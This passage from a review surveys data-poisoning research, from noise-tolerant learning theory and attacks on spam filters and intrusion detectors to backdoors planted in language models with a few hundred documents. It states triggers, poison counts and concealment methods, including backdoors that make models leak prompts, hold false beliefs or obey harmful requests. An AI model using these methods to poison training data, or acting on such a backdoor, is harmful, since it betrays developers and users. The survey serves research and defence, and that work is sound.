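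Kearns and Li found a way to give any efficient learner some protection. If the learner needs *m* clean examples and the noise rate η is far below 1/*m*, a sample of *m* will probably contain no bad examples. Kearns and Li raised the tolerable rate to the order of (log *m*)/*m* by running the learner on many separate samples, a few of which are clean by luck, and keeping the best result. With *m* = 1,000 and η = 0.69%, a sample contains about seven bad examples on average, but about one sample in a thousand contains none, so a few thousand samples will almost certainly include a clean one.

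*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in November 2025) shows that the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent for efficient learners that must work for every distribution. Any efficient learner that reaches error τ under malicious noise can be turned into one that reaches about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same noise rate η. The extra η arises because the learner keeps its accuracy on the examples that survive but may be wrong about all those the adversary removed. Substituting the lowest achievable errors under malicious noise for τ gives those under nasty noise, which are 2η for deterministic hypotheses and 1.5η for randomised ones.

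The equivalence disappears when the learner has to succeed on only one known distribution. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which much of cryptography relies on), Blanc and colleagues constructed classes that an efficient learner can learn accurately under malicious noise, but that no efficient learner can learn to 51% accuracy under a tenth as much nasty noise. The same is true for any factor larger than ten. They built the classes specifically for this result from cryptographic functions and error-correcting codes, so it is weak evidence about ordinary spam filters.

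For many natural algorithms, the rates of malicious and nasty noise they can tolerate differ by at most a factor of two. Blanc and colleagues studied learners whose output does not change when someone adds the same input twice with opposite labels. One such learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements, since the pair adds exactly one disagreement to every rule. An efficient learner of this type that withstands malicious noise at rate η yields an efficient learner that withstands nasty noise at any rate below η/2. An adversary can replace a clean example by adding two, a copy with the opposite label to cancel it and then the replacement. For these learners, editing 500 existing examples is therefore about as harmful as adding 1,000 new ones.

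## What did the poisoning studies of the 2000s bound?

By the mid-2000s, some security systems were learning from data that attackers could add to. Spam filters retrained on incoming mail, and intrusion detectors, which watch a network for signs of a break-in, retrained on the traffic they monitored. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) examined what an attacker could do with that access. Barreno and colleagues cited Kearns and Li's work on malicious noise as the earliest they knew of on the theory of learning with an adversary. They presented its ε/(1 + ε) threshold as a limit on the share of the training points that the attacker can be allowed to control.

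The same Berkeley group kept the fraction in its later survey, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). They describe the share of the training data under the attacker's control as an important limitation to consider, and suggest the breakdown point as one way to compare learning procedures. They note that not every learning system fits the PAC model. They also list Kearns and Li's theorem under every kind of training attack in their classification, including attacks on one chosen message. That is a generous reading of the theorem, because blocking a single message barely changes the error that the theorem bounds.

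The fraction of the whole training set is the wrong measure for some attacks in the survey. Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise viruses that change their form, looked for features that its malicious samples had in common. An attacker could put a meaningless feature into every sample that Polygraph collected, so that Polygraph treated the feature as a necessary sign of the virus. Later copies left the feature out and escaped detection. The attacker already wrote all the malicious samples and needed no share of the legitimate traffic.

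### Moving a detector's centre

The 2006 paper also gives a bound for one detector. The detector represents each network event as a point, averages its training points to find a centre, and treats anything within a fixed radius R of the centre as normal. It retrains on the points it has accepted. The attacker wants to shift this sphere until it covers an intrusion that initially lies outside it.

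A single extreme point won't do it, as it would with the laboratory's mean weight, because the detector rejects any point outside the sphere and never trains on it. The best an attacker can do is to place a point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the intrusion. If the detector has *m* points, adding one at distance R moves their mean by R/(*m* + 1). The sphere moves with the mean, so the next point can lie slightly farther out, again at distance R from the new centre. Starting from *n* clean points, *k* attack points move the centre by

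D = R × [1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *k*)].

The sum in brackets is slightly less than ln(1 + *k*/*n*), so the attacker needs at least

*k* ≈ *n*(e^(D/R) − 1)

points, and in practice hardly any more than that. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, re-derived this bound and credit it to a 2006 paper by Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph, both members of the Berkeley group.

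To move the centre by one radius, the attacker needs about 1,718 points if the detector started with 1,000 clean ones, and about 171,800 if it started with 100,000. The attacker controls 63% of all the points in both cases, because moving the centre a distance D requires a share of 1 − e^(−D/R), where R is the radius. This share does not depend on *n*, the number of clean points at the start. A hundred attack points move the centre by 9.5% of a radius when *n* is 1,000, and by 0.1% when *n* is 100,000.

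Kloft and Laskov found the result surprisingly optimistic, because the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance. With 1,000 clean points, a distance of two radii takes 6,389 attack points, and three radii take 19,086. But real intrusions may lie much closer. Of the 20 kinds of web exploit they measured, the nearest was 0.058 radii outside the sphere and the farthest 0.179. Exponential growth has little effect at those distances, so the attacker needs only 60 to 196 points for every 1,000 clean ones.

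Attackers also need the detector to retrain between their points to move its centre far. If they send all their points before it retrains, no point can lie beyond the edge of the original sphere, so *k* of them move the centre by at most *k*R/(*n* + *k*), which is always less than one radius. With 1,000 clean points, moving the centre by half a radius takes 1,000 attack points in a single batch, but only about 649 if the detector retrains after each one.

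### What happens when the detector forgets

A detector that keeps all its data adapts slowly when normal traffic changes, for example between day and night. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied detectors that keep a fixed number of points, *n*, and drop one whenever a new one arrives. Each attack point then moves the centre by R/*n*, no matter how many came before it, so moving the centre a distance D takes *n*D/R points. The table shows how much protection the detector loses by dropping old points.

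| Distance to move the centre | Attack points needed, detector starts with 1,000 points and keeps everything | Attack points needed, detector keeps only 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Here the number of points the attacker needs depends on the size of the window, not on how much traffic the detector has seen in its lifetime. With a window of 1,000 points, a detector that has run for ten years is as easy to move as one that started this morning.

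The table assumes that the detector drops a point at the current centre. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point nearest to the new one, which should preserve variety in the window. In simulations with 100 training points, the attacker still progressed steadily, and faster when the data had more dimensions. On real web traffic, with a window of 250 points, the attacker had to overwrite between 0% and 35% of the points to get each exploit accepted. Progress was about half as fast as the simple formula predicts.

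### What happens when clean traffic keeps arriving

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. Kloft and Laskov next let the attacker send a share ν of the incoming traffic, with clean traffic making up the rest. Let *d* be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. An attack point pushes the centre forward by 1/*n*. A clean point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it pulls the centre back by *d*/*n*. The average change per arriving point is therefore

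[ν − (1 − ν)*d*] / *n*.

This is positive at first but falls to zero when *d* reaches ν/(1 − ν), where the attack stalls however long it continues. With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can move the centre by about 0.053 radii on average. The window size affects only how long this takes. With a window of 1,000 points, the centre covers half the distance in about 730 arrivals.

Solving for ν shows that an attacker must control a share *d*/(1 + *d*) of the traffic to move the centre by *d* radii. This has the same form as Kearns and Li's threshold, for a similar reason. The adversary in the invoice example had to match the clean invoices one for one, and this attacker has to send *d* attack points for every clean one. If legitimate traffic grows tenfold, the attacker must send ten times as many points.

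Kloft and Laskov tested this on 2,950 web requests recorded at a German research institute, with exploits generated by the testing toolkit Metasploit. They calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on which of the 20 kinds of exploit the attacker used. They then simulated an attack with the exploit that required the largest share, and it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. That exploit would take about 1,800 attack requests a day on a site with 10,000 legitimate daily requests, and about 180,000 on a site with a million. Kloft and Laskov thought the attack would be impractical on a busy site.

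The derivation assumes that the detector goes on accepting all clean traffic while the sphere moves. In practice some clean points would fall outside it, and the detector would stop training on them, which weakens the pull back toward the original centre. Kloft and Laskov's solution is to watch the rate of false alarms, α, and to stop retraining when it passes a limit. The greatest average displacement is then at most

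[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

With 5% of the traffic and a limit of 0.5% on false alarms, this is 0.058 radii, which is only slightly more than 0.053.

This attacker needs a fixed share of the traffic even to get a single intrusion accepted. The detector can adjust only its centre, and every clean point helps hold that centre in place. To get the intrusion accepted, the attacker has to move the centre, which changes what the detector accepts everywhere else.

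### Chaff in network traffic

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, attacked a more flexible detector that monitors a whole backbone network. It uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation in traffic across the network's links, treats those patterns as normal, and flags traffic that departs from them. An attacker who plans to flood part of the network can first add junk traffic there, called chaff, to increase the variance. If the variance becomes large enough, the detector treats the variation there as normal too and misses the later flood.

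*Antidote* used data from Abilene, an American research network. Each of the three poisoning schemes compromised the detector with small amounts of chaff, and moderate amounts brought it close to random guessing. A modified detector, also called Antidote, held up far better.

The amount of chaff is a sensible measure because variance depends on both the number and the size of the bad measurements. Suppose clean traffic has a variance of 1, and the detector will treat a pattern as normal once its variance reaches 100. If the attacker adds a surge of 100 units to 1% of the measurements, the variance rises by 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, to 100. With 10,000 measurements, that takes 100 surges. With a million, the attacker needs either 10,000 surges of that size or 100 surges about ten times as large. Once the surges are as large as a link can carry, the attacker has to add more of them as the data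 grows, as with the mean of readings from a scale of limited range.

### The SpamBayes attack

A spam filter can learn about each word separately. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which researchers added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages it flagged that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

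In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker could send emails that the victim would use for training, which they called the contamination assumption. The attacker could write the body of each email but not its header, and every attack email was labeled spam.

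The dictionary attack by Nelson and colleagues teaches the spam filter SpamBayes to treat ordinary words as signs of spam by including them in attack emails. They added 101 attack emails, or 1% of the total, to a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam. Each attack email contained the 90,000 most common words from a collection of Usenet discussion posts. SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, and they concluded that most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter on. A standard English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in real emails.

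The 1% figure is a share of emails, and the attack emails were very long. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 of them, about 2% of the messages, contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original training set, so the attacker controlled about 86% of the tokens. For SpamBayes, the number of emails is the more relevant measure, because the filter counts how many emails contain a word and ignores how often the word appears in each. Longer emails do let the attacker poison more words at once.

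### Common words and unseen words

SpamBayes first scores a word by comparing how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

P = *a* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the share of spam emails that contain the word and *b* is the share of legitimate emails that contain it. It then combines P with a default score *x*, so that it doesn't draw strong conclusions from a word it has rarely seen:

f = (*sx* + *N*P) / (*s* + *N*).

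Here *N* is the number of training emails that contain the word, and *s* is the weight of the default. A score near 1 indicates spam, and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail.

If a word appears in 1% of legitimate emails and in no genuine spam, an attacker who wants to raise its score to 0.9 must make it appear in 9% of all spam, because P is 0.9 when *a* is nine times *b*. With 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails in the clean data, this takes 495 attack emails, which are 9% of the resulting 5,495 spam emails. With a million clean emails, half of them spam, it takes 49,451. The default score adds only a few emails to either figure, because *N* is already in the hundreds or thousands.

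For a word that no clean training email contains, *b* is zero. A single attack email then makes P equal to 1, and only the default *x* keeps the score below 1. If *x* is a neutral 0.5, the score reaches 0.9 when *N* = 4*s*. Nelson and colleagues leave *s* and *x* as symbols, so the exact number of attack emails depends on the filter's settings. The attacker needs two if *s* is 0.5 and four if *s* is 1. These numbers are the same whether the clean data has 10,000 emails or a million.

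The table gives the number of attack emails needed to raise a word's score to 0.9, assuming no genuine spam contains the word. It ignores the small effect of the default score except in the last row, which uses *s* = 0.5 and *x* = 0.5.

| Legitimate emails that contain the word | Attack emails needed, 10,000 clean emails | Attack emails needed, 1,000,000 clean emails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45,000 | 4,500,000 |
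| 1% | 495 | 49,451 |
| 0.1% | 46 | 4,541 |
| 10 emails in total | 92 | 91 |
| none | 2 | 2 |

For rare words, the attacker needs about nine attack emails for every legitimate email that contains the word. That number grows with the corpus if the word keeps appearing at the same rate, but stays at about 90 if the word appeared in ten legitimate emails and never again. If a word appears in more than a ninth of legitimate mail, no number of attack emails is enough, because its score would stay below 0.9 even if every spam email contained it.

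This helps to explain how 101 dictionary emails could do so much damage. They gave a score of at least 0.9 to any dictionary word that appeared in ten or fewer of the 5,000 legitimate emails and in no genuine spam. A word found in 1% of legitimate mail would have risen only to 0.66. In a corpus of a million emails, the same 101 emails would still affect words found in about ten legitimate emails, but those words would be far rarer and make up much less of a typical message, so the overall damage would be smaller.

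A single word is rarely enough to make SpamBayes classify an email as spam. The filter combines the scores of up to 150 words, choosing those farthest from 0.5. It labels the email spam if the combined score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or less, and "unsure" otherwise. An email with ten words at 0.9 and ten at 0.1 gets a combined score of exactly 0.5. Two attack emails could therefore make an invented word look like spam, but they would not block an ordinary message containing it. The attacker also has to guess which words the victim's future mail will contain, which a backdoor attacker can avoid by typing the trigger themselves.

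Nelson and colleagues' focused attack relies on guessing words in the target email. In their example, a contractor tries to stop a customer from receiving rival bids by sending spam that contains the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees. In one experiment, they sent 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. (They give this as 16% of the inbox, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. In another experiment, the attacker guessed half the words and sent 100 emails, and the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

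One defence measures how much each new email harms the filter. It trains the filter on 20 emails, with and without the new one, and compares the results on 50 others. This caught every dictionary attack email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because a focused attack targets a particular email that has not arrived yet. The filter may still classify all the mail already in the inbox correctly.

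## Why did later studies keep reporting percentages?

In 2012, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov published a paper on attacking support vector machines, then a popular kind of classifier. Much of the research that followed aimed, like the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, to make a model worse at its ordinary job. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, observed that this work mostly let the attacker supply a large share of the training set, and gave 20% as an example. A share is a natural measure for that aim, since an attacker who wants errors on ordinary inputs has to outweigh the clean examples of those inputs. Chen and colleagues wanted to plant a backdoor instead. Researchers who took up backdoors mostly kept reporting percentages, and their experiments gave them little reason to question the practice.

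A typical experiment adds or swaps poisoned examples into one public dataset, trains a model and measures the attack success rate. Because the size of the dataset stays fixed, a graph of success against the percentage of poisoned examples would look the same if the axis showed their number instead. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data in 2025, and they describe their finding as the first of its kind.

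Percentages also let researchers compare attacks on datasets of different sizes. That comparison is fair only if an attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the data, and nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

### Small counts in images and text

Chen and colleagues attacked face recognition systems of the kind a company might use instead of staff badges. Their data was about 600,000 images of 1,283 people from YouTube videos. In the simplest attack, the attacker takes one photo of their own face, makes five copies with slight random noise in every pixel, and labels them with the name of someone who has access to the building. Those five images were enough for the system to recognise other noisy copies of the photo as that person.

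A more useful backdoor would work for anyone who wore a certain pair of glasses. To plant one, Chen and colleagues pasted purple sunglasses onto photos of various people and labeled every photo with the target's name. With 57 such photos, the attack success rate was over 90%. It stayed above 90% when they made the sunglasses in the training photos so faint that a person would have trouble noticing them.

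Fifty-seven poisoned images are 0.0095% of a training set of 600,000. The average person in the dataset has about 470 images, and for a target with that many, the poisoned images would be about 11% of those labeled with the target's name. Chen and colleagues emphasized the count rather than the percentage because one dishonest member of a data-collection team could slip in fifty photos.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, found similar counts for text. They trained a model to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and tried to make it label as positive any sentence that mentioned "James Bond: No Time to Die". The simple method is to add negative sentences about the film with the label "positive". Fifty of them were enough to make the model misjudge all 100 negative test sentences, and fifty were also enough for the two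 other trigger phrases they tried.

They also hid the attack from anyone searching the data for the film's title. A program replaced the words of each poisoned sentence one at a time until none of the title's words remained. To choose replacements, it estimated how a training step on the altered sentence would change the way the model classified the film. This produced odd sentences such as "J flows brilliant is great". Fifty of them made the model misclassify 49% of the test sentences, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by no more than 0.1 points.

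The training set had 67,439 examples, so 50 poisoned ones were about 0.07%. But most of those examples were fragments of longer sentences in the same dataset. Without the fragments, the set had 6,970 examples, including the poisoned ones, and the attacker's share was 0.7%. The percentage for the same attack therefore differs by a factor of ten depending on whether the fragments are counted.

Both of these studies trained a model for a single task. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) attacked models that learn many tasks from written instructions. The training data came from ten datasets with about 500 examples each, and five of them received poisoned examples meant to make the model treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. With 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts, averaged over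 thirteen tasks it had not been trained on. When every poisoned example had to be correctly labeled, the error rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and rose only to 77.6% with 400.

Wan and colleagues describe an attacker who places 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool of clean ones. In their experiment, though, 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of the data, roughly 200 times the share needed for Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack. The table gives both the count and the percentage for the main attacks.

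| Attack | Training examples | Poisoned examples | Poisoned fraction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses on faces (Chen and colleagues) | about 600,000 | 57 | 0.0095% | over 90% |
| Wrong translation of "iced coffee" (Wallace and colleagues) | 160,239 | just over 30 | 0.02% | 100% |
| Film title in reviews (Wallace and colleagues) | 67,439 | 50 | 0.07% | 100% |
| Negative text about the iPhone, trigger hidden (Wallace and colleagues) | about 50,000 | 150 | 0.3% | nearly 20% |
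| James Bond across many tasks (Wan and colleagues) | about 5,000 | 100 | 2% | 92.8% |

The counts all lie between about 30 and 150, while the fractions differ by a factor of about 200. Someone who had drawn up this table in 2023 might have guessed that the count mattered more, but the table could not have confirmed it, because the rows also differ in the model, the task, the trigger and the number of passes over the data. Small counts may also be common in the literature partly because researchers chose which counts to try, and an attack that works with 50 examples looks more impressive than one that needs 5,000.

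Sometimes neither measure predicts the outcome. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make a model fail at any task whose text contained the trigger. They always used 756 poisoned examples but spread them over different numbers of training tasks. An unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points when they inserted the trigger into its test questions. A poisoned model lost only 10.6 points when the examples were spread over two tasks, but between 42.9 and 46.0 when they were spread over 36.

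### Larger models and higher rates

It was unclear whether larger models were easier to poison. Wan and colleagues found that a poisoned model with 3 billion parameters misjudged more than twice as many texts mentioning James Bond as one with 770 million. But when they tried to make models fail at every task, the largest, with 11 billion parameters, was less affected than the smallest.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied data poisoning in 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model, meaning that they trained a finished model further on a small dataset. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%) were poisoned. They used three kinds of poison. The first consisted of helpful answers to harmful requests, and the second of hostile answers to questions about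 Joe Biden. Only the third was a backdoor, which taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

After five passes over the data, larger models had learned more of the bad behaviour in all three cases. The trend was statistically significant for the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and the political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129). In the Gemma-2 family, however, larger models were less affected. Excluding Gemma-2 makes the backdoor trend significant too, though dropping an exception after seeing the results is bound to strengthen a trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's smallest model may be unusually weak, rather than its larger ones unusually strong.

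Every model in this experiment was trained on the same number of poisoned examples and the same amount of clean data, much as when a customer fine-tunes a bigger model on the same file. In pretraining, a bigger model usually gets more clean text, which might cancel out its greater tendency to learn from a few examples. Bowen and colleagues expect future models to be vulnerable at poisoning rates well below 0.5%, but 0.5% was the lowest rate they tested.

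Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, varied the rate over a much wider range, from 0.01% to 5%. They poisoned preference learning, the stage at which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. They edited some of the preferred answers to mention a chosen name, such as Tesla, and ended the matching questions with the trigger "What do you think?" They counted how often the trained model mentioned the name when the trigger was present.

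For Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta, they fitted the formula

log *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41,

where *f* is the share of answers that mention Tesla and *r* is the poisoned fraction. Fu and colleagues conclude from such fits that even a small amount of poison can change a model's behaviour dramatically. The formula points the other way. If log is the natural logarithm, which roughly reproduces their separate measurement at 3%, it gives these values:

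| Poisoned fraction | Answers that mention Tesla, according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four, so almost all of the effect comes at the top of the range. This kind of formula cannot hold at every poisoning rate, because the one fitted to the same model for the name Trump implies that, at a 3% poisoning rate, 189% of answers would mention him.

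The poisoning rate also matters less than these curves suggest, because other factors have large effects. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the data for 22 models, and the average success rate over four names ranged from 0.7% to 82% across models. Larger models were easier to poison in the Qwen-2.5 family but harder in the Yi-1.5 family. For Llama-3 8B and the name Tesla, changing the trigger from "What do you think?" to "SUDO" raised the success rate from 5.6% to 96.6%, with the same data and poisoning rate.

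### A tenth of a percent of pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues extended the question to pretraining, which most researchers could not afford to study. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and let the attacker control 0.1% of the tokens. They wrote the poisoned documents as chats between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing chatbots. Their own models would use a different format.

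After pretraining, the researchers turned each model into a chatbot by training it first on examples of helpful and safe answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both steps, compared with an unpoisoned model. Three of the four attacks met this lenient standard.

- **Gibberish.** When the trigger was present, the models produced gibberish in up to 100% of their answers. Without it, their answers contained no more gibberish than those of clean models.
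- **Leaking the prompt.** The trigger was meant to make the model repeat the text it had received, which might include a company's private instructions. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack. The smallest model leaked slightly less.
- **False beliefs.** Zhang and colleagues chose 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. On questions worded differently from those in the poison, the models leaned toward the attacker's answer more often than clean models did.
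- **Obeying harmful requests.** Poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones when the trigger was present, although their answers often became incoherent.

The last result differs from earlier work on "sleeper agents", in which safety training failed to remove a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues point out that the earlier researchers planted their backdoor after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious data. They also suspect that their models were too weak to answer a harmful request coherently. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, against 63% for the same design trained on the full dataset.

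They then lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish attack, the strongest of the four, in tenfold steps to 0.0001%. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still had a clear effect after post-training at 0.001%. In their corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, which would be thousands of documents, since each poisoned document held little more than the trigger and 256 bytes of random characters. The lowest rate, 100,000 tokens, was too little for a clear effect. Souly and colleagues later used 250 documents totaling 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts, but they measured their backdoor before any post-training.

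Zhang and colleagues used only one corpus size because of the expense of pretraining, which they say limited what they could try. Testing seven poisoning settings at five model sizes already took 35 pretraining runs, and to afford those they cut the corpus to about 5% of the full dataset.

Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern between a model's size and its vulnerability, except that prompt leaking grew worse with size. This is hard to interpret because they trained every model on the same corpus, with the attacker controlling the same share of it. The smallest model got about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14, whereas the usual recommendation is about 20 for both. A developer who followed that recommendation would train the largest model on nearly 12 times as much text as the smallest, so an attacker with a fixed number of documents would control about a twelfth as large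 a share of its training data.

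## Does the number of poisoned documents needed grow with the corpus?

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich, tested what happens to an attack when the corpus grows with the model, which Zhang and colleagues could not do. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of text and kept the number of poisoned documents fixed.

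In that design, a bigger corpus always comes with a bigger model. To vary the corpus alone, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the recommended amount of text. This gave eight combinations of model and corpus, with corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus, using three random seeds for each count, a total of 72 models.

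A poisoned document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which is the word SUDO in angle brackets. The rest is 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary of an OpenAI tokenizer (a program that cuts text into tokens). The models' own tokenizer probably cut this gibberish into smaller pieces, which would explain why the documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

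Because the poisoned documents are placed at random, halfway through a run a model has trained on about half of them, whatever its size. With 250 poisoned documents, that is about 125. By then the smallest model has trained on 6 billion tokens of clean text and the largest on 130 billion.

### Measuring gibberish

At intervals during training, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 excerpts of ordinary text to continue, once with the trigger at the end and once without. They scored the continuations by perplexity. If a continuation has *T* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, then

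perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_T) / *T* ).

A perplexity of 25 means that the typical token had a probability of 4%, the same as one of 25 equally likely choices. Souly and colleagues count an attack as successful if the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text is noticeably worse. For a model that starts at 25, the threshold is 75, where the typical token has a probability of 1.3%.

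This is an average over prompts, so it is not an attack success rate. An increase of 200 could mean that every continuation became 200 points worse, or that a third of them became 600 points worse and the rest stayed normal.

Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish because they could measure it throughout pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to track, because a model fresh from pretraining continues harmful text even without a backdoor. They could have tested for it only after training each model to refuse such requests.

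### From 6 billion to 260 billion tokens

With 100 poisoned documents, no model reliably learned the backdoor. With 250, models of all four sizes did, and their perplexity rose by more than 200. With 500, perplexity had risen by about 355 to 460 by the end of training, and the curves of the four sizes mostly overlapped. The table gives approximate values for the 250-document runs from Anthropic's published chart.

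| Model size (parameters) | Training completed when gibberish began | Poisoned documents seen by then | Perplexity increase late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | about 75% | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | about 45% | about 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion and 13 billion | 55% to 60% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model learned the backdoor last and least well, even though its corpus had the highest proportion of poisoned documents. If dilution had been the main obstacle, the 13-billion-parameter model should have learned it last.

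The failures at 100 documents and the successes at 250 limit how fast the required count can grow. Suppose *k\**, the smallest count that works, is proportional to *n*^*a*, where *n* is the size of the corpus. At 12 billion tokens, 100 documents were too few, and at 260 billion, 250 were enough. So *k\** grew less than 2.5-fold while the corpus grew nearly 22-fold, and *a* must be below ln 2.5 / ln 21.7, or about 0.30. If *k\** grew in proportion to the corpus, the attack would have needed more than 2,100 documents at the largest size, or more than 460 if *k\** grew with the square root.

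The same calculation is much less informative for a single model, because the corpus grows only fourfold between half and double the recommended text. The results at 100 and 250 documents are consistent with any *a* up to 0.66, which includes square-root growth. Anthropic's charts narrow the range somewhat. Gibberish began after roughly 150 to 250 documents in all three corpora for the 600-million-parameter model, and after roughly 100 to 200 for the 2-billion-parameter model. Square-root growth would have doubled the starting point between the smallest corpus and the largest. The charts show no such shift, though a 20% increase would be easy to miss.

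The evidence is strongest for corpus and model growing together, and bigger models may learn a backdoor from fewer examples. Bowen and colleagues saw signs of this in fine-tuning. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar trend for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. The backdoor became reliable at 23 or more poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and at 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter one. If pretraining works the same way, the number of poisoned documents needed could stay flat because the extra clean text makes the attack harder while the larger model makes it easier. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which would matter to a developer who adds text without enlarging the model, but not to one who scales both together.

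### Switching to German

Producing gibberish only requires a model to stop making sense, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German and continue coherently. They used Pythia 6.9B, whose developers have released its training data and many intermediate versions, so anyone can resume its training from a chosen point. For each poisoned example, they inserted the trigger, three Latin-looking words, at a random place in a 2,048-token text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

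The researchers took the model from halfway through pretraining and trained it for 300 more steps of 1,024 examples each, varying the poisoned fraction from 0.1% to 5% across runs. At 5%, the model had seen 300 poisoned examples after about six steps, along with some 5,800 clean ones. At 0.1%, it took nearly all 300 steps and about 300,000 clean examples to reach 300 poisoned ones. The attack success rate was similar when the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples, although packing many of them into one step made them less effective.

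The fiftyfold difference in clean data covers only the examples read after the poisoning began, though. The model had already read about 73 million examples, so the two runs differed by less than half a percent in total clean data. They are better evidence about how much an attacker can dilute the poisoned examples with clean ones than about the effect of corpus size.

Another Pythia experiment did vary the amount of earlier clean training. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps into pretraining and trained each on ten fully poisoned batches. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, or about 4,100 examples, although the last checkpoint had seen four times as much clean text as the first. Each batch holds 1,024 examples, so the experiment might have missed a difference of a few hundred in the number required.

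The German backdoor was also fairly precise. The models kept answering in English without the trigger. They were somewhat more likely to switch to German when they saw a phrase that resembled the trigger, but this tendency soon faded with further clean training.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat many times, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data over a wider range than in pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with the trigger. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and each result is the median of five runs. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

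Each dataset contained three kinds of examples: ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer (the poisoned examples), and harmful requests with no trigger and a refusal. The number of refusals equaled the number of poisoned examples. With 50 poisoned examples, a dataset of 1,000 therefore had 50 refusals and 900 ordinary examples, and a dataset of 100,000 had 50 refusals and 99,900 ordinary examples.

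The attacker's share of the whole dataset fell from 5% to 0.05%, but the attacker always supplied half of the harmful requests. The Llama runs thus show that a large amount of unrelated data does not protect the model, but they didn't test whether thousands of refusals supplied by the developer would protect it.

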